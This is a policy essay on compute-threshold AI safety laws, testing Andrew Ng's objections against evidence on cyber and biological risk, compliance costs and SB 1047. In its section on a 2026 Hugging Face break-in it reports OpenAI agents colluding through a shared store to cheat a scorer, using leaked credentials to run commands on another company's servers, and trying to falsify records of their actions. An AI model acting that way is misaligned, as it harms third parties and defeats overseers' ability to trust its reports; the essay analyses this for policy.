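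Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, reply that every threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and that governments set speed limits even though little changes between 65 and 66 miles per hour. They accept that any compute threshold will become obsolete, and conclude that a way of updating it may be the most important part of an AI law.

The comparison with speed limits addresses the objection to the exact number, but not the objection that it is unclear which way to move it. A government that raises a speed limit knows it is allowing more danger in return for faster travel. With compute, a government could raise or lower the threshold and present either change as keeping the law up to date. The right choice depends on whether a given ability stays dangerous.

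If banks and hospitals fix the software flaws that today's models can find, a model with the same skill will be much less dangerous in three years, and the threshold can rise as the most advanced models get bigger. But a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen might be just as dangerous in 2030 as in 2026, because defences against disease improve slowly. The threshold would have to fall to keep covering such models as they get cheaper to train.

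Regulators could not keep lowering the threshold for long. With efficiency growing tenfold a year, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would need to fall to 10²³ after three years to cover the same level of danger. Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³ in May 2025, so the law would soon apply to hundreds of models, nearly all of them harmless. Raising the threshold can therefore exclude ordinary models, but covering dangerous models below it requires another method, such as the European Commission's power to designate individual models.

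### Ways of updating a threshold

The EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Its examples of possible reasons are better algorithms, which would justify lowering the threshold, and more efficient hardware, which would justify raising it. The Commission can make the change without a new law, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments have at least three months to object. The EU amended the Act itself in 2026, according to the updated version of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The threshold still appears to be 10²⁵, so the Commission seems not to have used this power.

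Under President Biden's order, the 10²⁶ threshold was to apply only until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions, which it would then update regularly. President Trump revoked the order before the department had replaced the number, and California, New York and Illinois later put the same figure into their statutes.

California's Department of Technology can only recommend a new threshold in its yearly review, so the legislature would have to make the change. This largely removes Engine's worry that regulators could move the threshold on their own, but the process is slow. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the compute needed for a given ability could fall by a factor of ten between recommendations. A change in California also would not alter the separate definitions in New York and Illinois.

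Arnold and Bernardo recommend that a law also state the purpose of its threshold, to keep officials from extending it to ordinary chatbots. In their example, future updates could cover only the most advanced models so far in some field or models that substantially increase a particular risk. This would prevent the worst overreach, but an official could still either raise the threshold to follow the most advanced models or lower it to keep covering the risk.

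Kumar and Manning examined a threshold that a regulator would reset every three months to a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model so far. They expect it to cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a 90% range of roughly 6 to 35, while the number above a fixed threshold keeps growing. After Grok 4's release, the threshold would have been about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, low enough to include GPT-5.

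A moving threshold also has drawbacks. A company planning a long training run could not be sure whether the law would cover the finished model, though advance notice is one of the main reasons to use compute. One very large run could raise the threshold enough to exempt every competitor, without any change to their models. The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run, which developers now rarely disclose.

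None of the AI safety laws in force uses a threshold of this kind. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, a January 2025 export rule, came closest. It restricted the export of closed models' parameters if the models were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted any model less powerful than the best open-weight model. The exemption would have widened as open models improved. The Trump administration abandoned the framework in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

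An expiry date would force the legislature to reconsider the number, since the threshold would lapse unless legislators renewed it. But a useful rule could also lapse because legislators are busy or deadlocked. The US ban on certain semi-automatic rifles ended this way in 2004, ten years after Congress passed it. California and the EU have relied on review instead.

Duties could also expire model by model. Arnold and Bernardo suggest exempting a model that has fallen out of use, or that has been available for months without materially adding to the risk in question. This would relieve developers of duties for older models without changing the threshold for new ones. The EU has a limited version of this, in which a developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a model's designation as a systemic risk after six months, based on new facts.

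## Whether the rules overreact to the danger

Ng's third premise is that supporters of size thresholds exaggerate the catastrophes they want to prevent. Even if they do, the rules may not be an overreaction. A rule is an overreaction if its burden is out of proportion to the expected harm it prevents, which is the size of the harm multiplied by how much the rule lowers its probability. A law that imposes little burden may therefore be worth having even if the danger is remote, but a law that does nothing to reduce a danger is an overreaction however terrible that danger is.

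Suppose a law costs $10 million a year in total. If it guards against a $1 billion disaster, about the smallest that the American state laws count as catastrophic, it would have to lower the yearly chance of that disaster by one percentage point to be worthwhile. For a $1 trillion disaster, lowering the chance by one in 100,000 would be enough.

Most of the public argument is about how likely a catastrophe is. There is much less evidence about how much any particular rule would lower that probability. A rule's burden is also hard to measure, because it includes useful work with AI that the rule delays or prevents, as well as the money companies spend on compliance.

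### Ng's estimate of the risk of extinction

In his Senate statement, Ng complained that most arguments for extinction by AI boil down to "it could happen", which nobody can disprove. He proposed a Fermi estimate instead, a rough calculation in which one lists the steps that would have to occur, guesses the probability of each, and multiplies. His example covered the next 100 years:

1. One of the world's top AI systems goes rogue and adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity (less than 0.1%).
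2. The other leading systems fail to notice it and stop it (less than 1%).
3. The rogue system gains the means to kill everyone, for instance through nuclear weapons (less than 1%).

The product is 1 in 10 million. Ng offered the calculation as an illustration of the method and said that some of its assumptions were debatable, though he believed the risk was "vanishingly small". With about 8 billion people alive, that chance amounts to 800 expected deaths over the century, or eight a year, so only a rule that cost very little would be proportionate.

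Multiplying the probabilities in this way is correct only if each one is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The third figure should therefore be the chance that a rogue system gains the means to cause extinction, given that no other system has stopped it. A system that can go unnoticed by every other leading AI is probably unusually capable, and it has had time to act, so it is also more likely than most to obtain something dangerous. The first two steps may also be linked. Companies train their models in similar ways, and whatever made one system go rogue could also affect the systems that Ng relies on to catch it.

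If the second figure were 50% and the third 10%, the result would be 1 in 20,000, which is 500 times Ng's estimate and amounts to about 4,000 expected deaths a year. These figures are also only illustrative and have no better foundation than Ng's. The first figure is just as uncertain. It covers every leading system that anyone builds in a century, so if there were a thousand, each could have only about a one-in-a-million chance of going rogue in this way.

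Ng's estimate also covers only one scenario. Other routes to extinction, such as several AI systems acting together or a person using AI to make a pathogen, would add to the total risk. Malo Bourgon, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at the same Senate forum. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), he argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI. Neither Ng, who thought the danger negligible, nor Bourgon, who thought it the likely outcome, had data that could settle the matter.

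The state laws also cover disasters far smaller than extinction, so they do not depend on extinction being likely. Ng's estimate is almost irrelevant to those smaller disasters. But his statement also included forecasts about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and there are now three years of evidence relevant to those forecasts.

### Cyberattacks

Ng expected AI that finds software vulnerabilities to help defenders more than attackers. He pointed to open-source software, which he said was often very secure because anyone can look for vulnerabilities and people fix them quickly. He made one exception, for an attacker that has much better AI than its target has.

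Anthropic's Mythos Preview tested this forecast in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Without human guidance, the model also worked out how to exploit many of the flaws. Anthropic did not release it to the public, but gave it to about 50 organisations, most of which make or maintain important software, so that they could fix their code first.

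Some of the results support Ng. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Businesses used another Claude model, available to any enterprise customer, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. These defenders had paid staff and were mostly repairing their own code.

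Open-source software, Ng's main example, fared worse. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious vulnerabilities to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. That count was early, since maintainers normally get 90 days to patch a flaw before it becomes public. But many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

Writing for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) compared Anthropic's claims with its public records in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. In September, Anthropic had 26,153 findings but had still passed fewer than a tenth to maintainers. Its ledger listed 202 as fixed, and its dashboard listed 421. Even 421 is under 2% of the findings, although many of the rest may be trivial or mistaken.

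Garrity also found support for Ng's suspicion of hype. Among the vulnerabilities that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical in severity, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. If he is right, Anthropic has exaggerated what is special about its model, which also powers a security product it sells. But attackers would then already have tools about as good, and the danger would be more widespread than Anthropic suggested.

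Ng was therefore right about well-staffed defenders but too optimistic about open-source software. The exception he allowed has turned out to be the main worry. Finding a vulnerability now takes much less work than fixing it, and anyone who has not yet fixed theirs is exposed. Ng accepted this in June, when he called the risk legitimate.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 is more directly relevant to Ng's estimate of extinction risk. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate at its offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found.

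OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills, each supposedly isolated from the others. Some had been given impossible tasks by mistake. While looking for a way to cheat, agents found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They were looking for information about how the automated scorer worked, and targeted Hugging Face's servers as a possible source. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the open internet, and the next day agents were running their own commands on the company's servers. About 700 took part.

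Ng justified his figure of 0.1% partly by saying that advanced AI systems already know that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm. These agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating. His second figure assumed that other AI systems would raise the alarm or step in. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined it. But the agents were copies of a few OpenAI models, and Ng was counting on a wider range of systems, including those of other companies.

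Other findings are more reassuring. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and the investigation found no evidence that they were trying to hurt anyone. Many looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, but whenever they gave a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer rather than people. They were also far from the third step in Ng's scenario, since breaking into a technology company is much easier than gaining control of nuclear weapons. But Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that the agents kept coordinating after they had found the answers, so trying to pass the test may not explain everything they did.

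After the Senate forum, Ng tried to get ChatGPT to "kill us all" and failed, according to Thubron in *Google Brain co-founder tests AI doomsday threat*. That tested whether a model would refuse an obviously murderous request. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had an ordinary goal and pursued it by means that nobody had authorised, which is closer to what worries people about losing control of AI.

METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Neither term comes with a number, but the change moved Anthropic away from Ng's view.

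### Biological weapons

Ng argued that laboratory work would be the obstacle for an attacker trying to make a biological weapon with AI's help. He compared that help to ChatGPT's advice on winning an Olympic medal. ChatGPT will sensibly tell you to find a good coach and train hard, but winning is still very difficult. He said most of the biologists he had asked agreed that making a biological weapon would be hard even with AI.

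Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work in biology. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and about half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups said YouTube helped them most.

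The trial supports Ng, but so few people succeeded that it could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They supplied a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

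AI does much better when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet and even outperformed experts. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 model, released in 2025, beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Ng's point about laboratory work would explain why people with access to such knowledgeable models still struggled in the lab.

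Experts and forecasters had expected AI to help more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, including virologists, biosecurity experts and forecasters with good records, to predict the trial's results. Their median prediction was that 27% of the group with AI would succeed, about five times the actual figure. The virologists' median was 40%. This is good evidence for Ng's claim that even experts tend to overestimate AI's dangers.

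The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate was 0.3% before they saw the trial's results and 0.2% afterwards. When they imagined a future trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, their median rose from 0.3% to 0.7%.

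Those answers allow a rough check of whether a rule is proportionate to the danger. Multiplying the extra 0.4 percentage points of risk by $1 trillion in damage gives an expected $4 billion of damage a year. A rule that removed 1% of the extra risk would be worth $40 million a year. But if AI helps novices no more than it seemed to in 2025, both the extra risk and the benefit of the rule may be close to zero.

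Newer models are more capable than those in the trial, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about new weapons for Mythos 5.2 in November. In one exercise with bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. But no plan from these exercises has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but doubted that its methods would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic's assessments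 are weaker evidence than a randomised trial because the company is judging its own product and the assessments rely heavily on opinion.

Ng argued that AI will probably let rich pharmaceutical companies create many new cures quickly and cheaply before it lets a terrorist with few resources make a dangerous organism, so those cures would serve as an early warning. This is a useful idea, but new medicines spend years in clinical trials and weapons don't need them, so a regulator would have to watch early laboratory results. It would also give little warning about governments, which can be as well funded as any drug company. According to Anthropic, US intelligence agencies think that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

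### Acting before there is proof

Many supporters of early rules accept that the evidence is thin. Their precautionary argument is that a government should act before anyone can prove that a harm is coming if that harm would be enormous and irreversible. The speed of AI progress makes the argument stronger. Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, reminded the Senate forum that the most advanced model of 2019 could not reliably count to ten (Bengio, 2023, *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*). If a legislature waits for a disaster before starting on a law, another disaster may happen before the law passes.

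By itself, this argument justifies too much, because people can imagine almost any technology causing a catastrophe. It can also count against regulation. Ng points out that AI may help people respond to pandemics and climate change, so slowing it down could also lead to deaths, which would be just as irreversible. A cautious government has to compare the two risks, which requires a rough idea of their probabilities.

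Ng argues that no regulation is often better than too much. In the hair-braiding example from *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, he would rather accept a tiny risk of infection than stifle the whole trade. Few people would disagree, but the harm from hair braiding is familiar and usually limited to a few customers, so a state that drops the licence and regrets it can bring it back, whereas a government that was wrong about an engineered pandemic could not undo the mistake.

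Ng's comparison also leaves out the option of a little regulation. Over-regulation is by definition more than the danger justifies, so it is unsurprising that doing nothing is sometimes better. The state laws mostly require disclosure, which is much less demanding than hundreds of hours of compulsory training. Ng's example is more useful as a warning about how long rules last. Licensing requirements for hair braiders have survived in many states although braiding is very safe, which weakens the argument, often made by supporters of light AI rules, that a legislature can repeal them if the danger turns out to be small.

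### The burden of each kind of duty

Reporting is the easiest duty to justify while the danger is uncertain, because the reports help show whether anything stricter is necessary. Ng wants agencies to estimate the probability of each catastrophe, which they could hardly do without information from developers. He opposes burdensome reporting by developers, but he should object less to a duty to report serious incidents than to most reporting duties, since a company with no incidents would have almost nothing to report.

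The investigation at OpenAI shows what happens without such a duty. The researchers had six days and excluded earlier incidents during training. OpenAI could remove any confidential information from their account. They say they disclosed every removal that mattered to their conclusions, and they praise the company's openness. But another company could have refused to let them in.

Publishing a safety plan is more work, because employees have to write the plan and then follow it. The burden is lighter for companies that already have one. Anthropic, for example, uses a single compliance framework for California's law and the European Union's code of practice. But a law may change little at the most careful companies, because they already have plans, so most of its benefit would have to come from the others. California's requirement had been in force for six months when the agents attacked Hugging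 Face, and it probably applied to OpenAI. Plans may have prevented other failures, so this one doesn't show that they are useless. But nobody has shown that they prevent much, so the case for requiring them depends mainly on the burden being small.

An outside audit costs more, and its value depends on what the auditor examines. Illinois will require auditors to check whether large developers have complied with the law. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has not made clear what test result would have led it to conclude that a model could help with new biological weapons. An auditor could confirm that the company ran the tests it had promised and still be unable to tell whether its standard for danger was right. To judge that, the auditor would need to see the evidence itself, as the investigators at OpenAI did when they received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Such access is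 a bigger burden because it exposes trade secrets, so it is easier to justify for a few very large companies than for every developer above a compute threshold.

Liability works differently, since a company pays mainly when something goes wrong. If a developer had a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of owing $500 million, the expected cost would be $50,000 a year. Anyone who thinks catastrophes are extremely unlikely should therefore expect liability for them to cost little on average. Liability can still be a heavy burden, because one judgment could bankrupt a small firm, and lawyers are expensive even for a company that wins. Ng's objection to making developers pay for other people's misuse does not apply to the Hugging Face attack, in which a company's own agents did the damage. Liability for that kind of harm is much easier to defend than liability for what strangers do with an open-weight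 model.

A power to block a model's release imposes the largest burden, because everyone who would have used the model loses its benefits while the order lasts. Even voluntary restrictions can make a model much less useful. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, so it was of little use to biologists with ordinary questions. A power to block releases would also not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes mainly to an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release.

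The proposed FRONTIER Act grants a narrower power. It requires a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and each order lasts only 90 days unless renewed. If the finding is trustworthy, a 90-day delay could be proportionate. But the evidence so far would not justify holding back every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations until its developer had proved it safe.

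## Whether the rules hold back innovation

Ng's fourth premise is that duties on model building slow innovation, especially open-weight work. A law could do this by making models more expensive to produce, delaying their release, making developers afraid of being sued, or leading them to withhold parameters they would otherwise have published. A law can have one of these effects without the others. For example, a duty to publish a report costs money but need not delay a release. A liability rule may cost a company nothing until its lawyers advise against releasing a model.

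### The fixed cost of compliance

Much of the cost of complying with a safety law is about the same for a cheap model as for an expensive one. A $2 million compliance programme is 2% of the cost of a $100 million training run but 40% of the cost of a $5 million run. The burden therefore depends mostly on whether the law covers cheap runs. At the 2024 rental prices that Heim and Koessler estimated, the same programme would add about 3% to the cost of a run at the American threshold and about 29% to the cost of one at the European threshold.

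The $2 million is only an assumption. The most detailed published estimate is in *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules than those then being negotiated. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, it estimates €362,500 for five extra employees to test the model for three months, €101,162 for outside experts to evaluate it, and €360,000 for the company to write technical documents and run a quality management system. Larger models would need longer tests, but the documents and quality management would cost the same.

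The Future Society compared these costs with the total investment needed to build a model, including the full purchase price of the chips and a year of salaries. The last column below instead compares the same costs with Heim and Koessler's estimates of the cost of renting chips, treating one euro as one dollar.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Compliance cost | Share of total investment | Share of chip rental |
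|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €0.82 million | 1.34% | about 118% |
| 10²⁵ | €0.98 million | 0.42% | about 14% |
| 10²⁶ | €1.41 million | 0.07% | about 2% |

Both comparisons are somewhat skewed. A company can use the chips it buys for many models, so charging their whole price to one model makes compliance look too cheap. The rental price leaves out salaries and failed experiments, which makes compliance look too expensive. For a small developer near the European threshold, the true share is probably between 0.4% and 14%. That range is too wide to support the claim that the cost is "negligible".

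The estimate also covers a European Parliament draft, not the final Act. The Future Society chose that draft as the most demanding one available and assumed high San Francisco salaries. But it counted only work companies were not already doing, and gave no separate figure for protecting a model from theft, which could be expensive for a company with weak security.

Opponents of the Act can point to much larger figures. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates that compliance could add up to 17% to the cost of an AI system, and up to €400,000 for some types of system. These figures are for individual AI systems, such as hiring software, and the 17% dates from 2021, before the draft Act had any rules for general-purpose models. They are therefore better evidence about the cost of regulating applications, the approach Ng prefers, than about the cost of size thresholds.

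The best-known estimate of the cost of complying with New York's RAISE Act comes from Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) used several leading language models to estimate how many hours a developer would need to comply with an early version of the bill. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At an assumed $200 an hour, the first year would cost between about $210,000 and $560,000, at most 0.6% of the $100 million a model had to cost for that version of the bill to apply.

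A language model's guess is weak evidence about a company's costs, and Rinehart treated the wide range as a sign that the burden was unpredictable. The RAISE Act bill also included yearly outside audits, which New York later dropped. Still, Rinehart used the same method in *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* (2025) to estimate that AB 1018, a use-based bill on automated decisions, would cost each firm $2 million to $6 million over ten years. At $200 an hour, the RAISE Act estimate is $0.7 million to $3.4 million over the same period, and the act would apply to far fewer firms. If the method has any value, it suggests that regulating applications would cost the economy more than regulating models.

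California's SB 53 has no comparable estimate. The Legislature's fiscal analysis lists costs to the state, such as enforcing whistleblower protections and perhaps running a public computing cluster.

The revenue test in the state laws limits the problem of fixed costs. A $2 million programme is at most 0.4% of yearly revenue for a company that earns $500 million or more. If a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs only $7 million by 2030, the programme would equal 29% of the cost of the run, but still at most 0.4% of the company's revenue. A smaller company above the compute threshold has only the lighter disclosure duties. The EU has no revenue test for systemic-risk duties, so Ng's objection has more force there, especially as chips get cheaper.

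### Delay

Delaying a release can cost far more than the paperwork. For a model that would earn $500 million a year, a one-month delay costs about $42 million in revenue, around twenty times the cost of the compliance programme. The real loss would usually be smaller because customers can keep paying for the previous model, though they may switch to a competitor.

No size-based law in force requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. In the EU, a developer may have to notify the Commission before it finishes training a model, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*.

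The required testing could still take time. The Future Society assumed that extra internal tests would last about four months for a model at 10²⁵ FLOP and more than five at 10²⁶. Open-weight models are about six or seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, so a company that spent five months only testing a finished model could lose most of that lead. But developers can test earlier versions during training, and they already do many of these tests voluntarily. A law adds delay only if its tests take longer than the ones the company would have done anyway.

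### SB 1047 and the fear of liability

California's SB 1047 never took effect, but its opponents and its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, argued about its likely effects in unusual detail. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the March 2024 version. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out any "hazardous capability", such as giving significant help with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberattack that caused $500 million in damage. The developer would have had to certify this conclusion under penalty of perjury.

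A developer that could not rule out such an ability had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. It had to test the model after training and could not release it if an unreasonable risk of serious harm remained. It also had to certify its compliance every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties could reach 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

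That version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and models likely to perform about as well. The second test would have kept dangerous models covered as training became more efficient. But if efficiency grew tenfold in a year, the law would also have covered a $7 million model that performed as well as a $70 million model from the year before. By July the legislature had replaced this test with a requirement that the model also cost at least $100 million to train. The change removed most of the fixed-cost problem for small developers, but it meant the bill would not cover cheaper models that reached the same dangerous abilities.

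The bill did not make developers liable simply because someone misused their models, although Ng had objected in *Blenders Versus Bombs* that they would be liable for misuse they could not prevent. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, a letter of 1 July to the start-up investor Y Combinator and to Andreessen Horowitz, explained that only the state's attorney general could sue. The attorney general would have to show that the developer had failed to test the model or to take steps against catastrophic risk, and that a catastrophe had followed. Wiener somewhat understated the exposure, since the bill also allowed court action over an imminent threat, according to the committee's analysis. But Ng's comparison with a motor maker liable for every guided bomb does not apply, because a developer who took proper precautions would owe nothing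 under the bill.

Developers would have had difficulty knowing which precautions were enough. In *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), its reply of 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz complained that the bill required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk but explained only that this did not mean certainty. Auditors had no accepted tests or standards to use. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Wiener answered a similar complaint from Representative Zoe Lofgren by pointing to new draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and added that a legislature that waited for complete standards would never pass anything. That is a fair defence of acting early, but it implies that the first companies to comply would have had to guess which precautions the law required.

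Wiener also argued that injured people could already sue any developer, large or small, under ordinary negligence law. Andreessen Horowitz replied that contracts between software developers and users often prevent negligence claims for purely financial losses. But a hospital patient hurt in a cyberattack has no contract with the developer, and the injury is not purely financial. The stronger reply is that courts are reluctant to hold the makers of general-purpose tools responsible for crimes other people commit with them, so the bill could have created liability that existing law allows in theory but courts rarely impose.

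The dispute about perjury was similar. Y Combinator had claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener called this false because perjury requires a knowing lie, not an honest prediction that turns out wrong. Andreessen Horowitz largely accepted the legal point but expected executives to worry anyway about swearing to uncertain judgments of risk. It predicted that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates less informative. That seems plausible, and it would have made the bill less effective as a safety measure as well as more costly.

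### Fine-tuned models and the August amendments

The bill also covered a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Andreessen Horowitz objected that this rule applied no matter how little the fine-tuning cost, so start-ups could not rely on Wiener's promise that the bill affected only models costing more than $100 million. The firm was right that the bill set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, but at Heim and Koessler's prices, that much fine-tuning would have cost about $21 million in chip rental alone, which few start-ups could afford.

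The firm counted three existing models above 3 × 10²⁵ operations, including Llama 3.1 405B, to show how many models might soon be covered. That count does not support its argument, because those totals were for training from scratch. The bill applied that figure to additional training of a model that was already covered, which at the time usually took a tiny fraction of the compute.

Andreessen Horowitz also said that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. But the bill placed its main duties on the original developer, and only a company that did a great deal of fine-tuning would have become a developer itself. This would have protected small companies that adapted other people's models, while making the original developer more responsible for what those companies did.

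In August the legislature removed the criminal penalty for perjury and dropped the proposed agency, the Frontier Model Division. It replaced "reasonable assurance" with a duty to take reasonable care, which courts already use in negligence cases. The attorney general could now seek penalties only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Fine-tuning would count under the bill only if it cost more than $10 million. That cost threshold would have changed little at first, since 3 × 10²⁵ operations already cost about $20 million, but it would have protected smaller companies within about two years as chips became cheaper.

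These changes addressed several of the most specific objections, but not the general one that the state should not regulate model building. On 12 September, *Request for Veto* (2024), from the venture capital trade association NVCA, still asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill, and he did later that month. Because the bill never became law, nobody can observe how much fear of liability it would have caused.

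SB 53, which Wiener wrote the following year, avoids most of the dispute. The law firm ZwillGen notes that it omits the full shutdown requirement, the procedures before training, and penalties based on computing cost. According to the California Assembly's *SB 53*, amendments also removed a planned audit requirement and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that these and other protections were given up after industry lobbying.

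The remaining penalties are small for a large company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) puts the maximum fine at $1 million for each violation of a company's own safety framework, though what counts as a violation is unclear. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a small developer, €15 million could be twice the cost of a training run at the European threshold. A regulator would probably not impose the maximum for a minor mistake, but a small company may not want to rely on that.

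### Whether developers withhold open-weight models

Rules that depend on a developer controlling its model are hardest for open-weight developers to follow, because they lose that control when they publish the parameters. If the law requires such control, a company can comply only by keeping the model private.

Critics of SB 1047 focused on its shutdown requirement. Wiener said the requirement had never applied to models outside the developer's possession, and the legislature amended the bill in the summer of 2024 to make this clear. Andreessen Horowitz disagreed in August, arguing that the exemption covered only modified versions. The firm also argued that developers could not know before training whether a model would be covered, so they would have to build a shutdown switch into every model. This second argument is unconvincing because developers choose how much compute to use and can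 estimate its cost.

The duty to prevent serious harm was a bigger problem for open-weight models than the shutdown requirement. Under the March version, developers had to consider abilities that would appear only after outside experts had modified the model. Since users can remove an open-weight model's safety training, the developer could not rely on that training to make a dangerous model acceptable. It might have to withhold any model that had a dangerous ability and publish only models that lacked it.

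The bill was meant to prevent the release of truly dangerous models, but it would harm innovation when inconclusive tests led a cautious developer to withhold a model that was safe to publish. Much of this harm would fall on other companies and on universities, which could have adapted the model for free. A developer that earns little from publishing a model has no strong reason to take legal risks for their benefit.

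Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, examine this problem for European and British law. If governments regulate everyone who modifies a model, they have to oversee a large and growing number of developers, many of them small and without enough information about the original model to judge its risks. If governments instead make the original developer responsible for later modifications, that developer may restrict modifications too much. Williams and colleagues expect some duties on original developers to be necessary. They would also place duties on companies that modify models, but only on those that could raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

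Similarly, under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model takes on the duties of a developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or over $2 million in chip rental at 2024 prices. Nearly all companies that fine-tune models use far less.

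The EU AI Act also exempts open-weight models from some of its documentation duties, but not if they pose systemic risk. A developer whose open-weight model crosses 10²⁵ FLOP therefore loses an exemption and gains new duties. The American state laws treat open and closed models alike and do not prevent anyone from publishing weights, so they give developers much less reason to withhold weights.

Nobody has measured how often developers have withheld open-weight models because of size thresholds. This would be hard to measure, since companies also withhold models to protect their profits or because they consider them dangerous, and they rarely explain why.

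### Whether developers stay below the threshold

Companies sometimes limit their growth to stay below a legal threshold. In France, a firm with 50 or more employees must meet extra requirements, such as setting up a works council and following special procedures for large layoffs. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), by the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, studied French firms between 1995 and 2007. It found unusually many firms with just under 50 employees and far fewer with just over. It estimated that the rules acted like a 2.3% tax on labour for the firms they covered, and that the total cost to the economy was 3.4% of GDP, or would have been 0.9% if wages had been free to fall.

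Most of that cost came from changes in firms' behaviour rather than time spent on paperwork. Productive firms stayed too small, and the rules reduced employment because wages did not adjust. If AI developers reacted the same way to compute thresholds, estimates of compliance costs would miss much of the harm.

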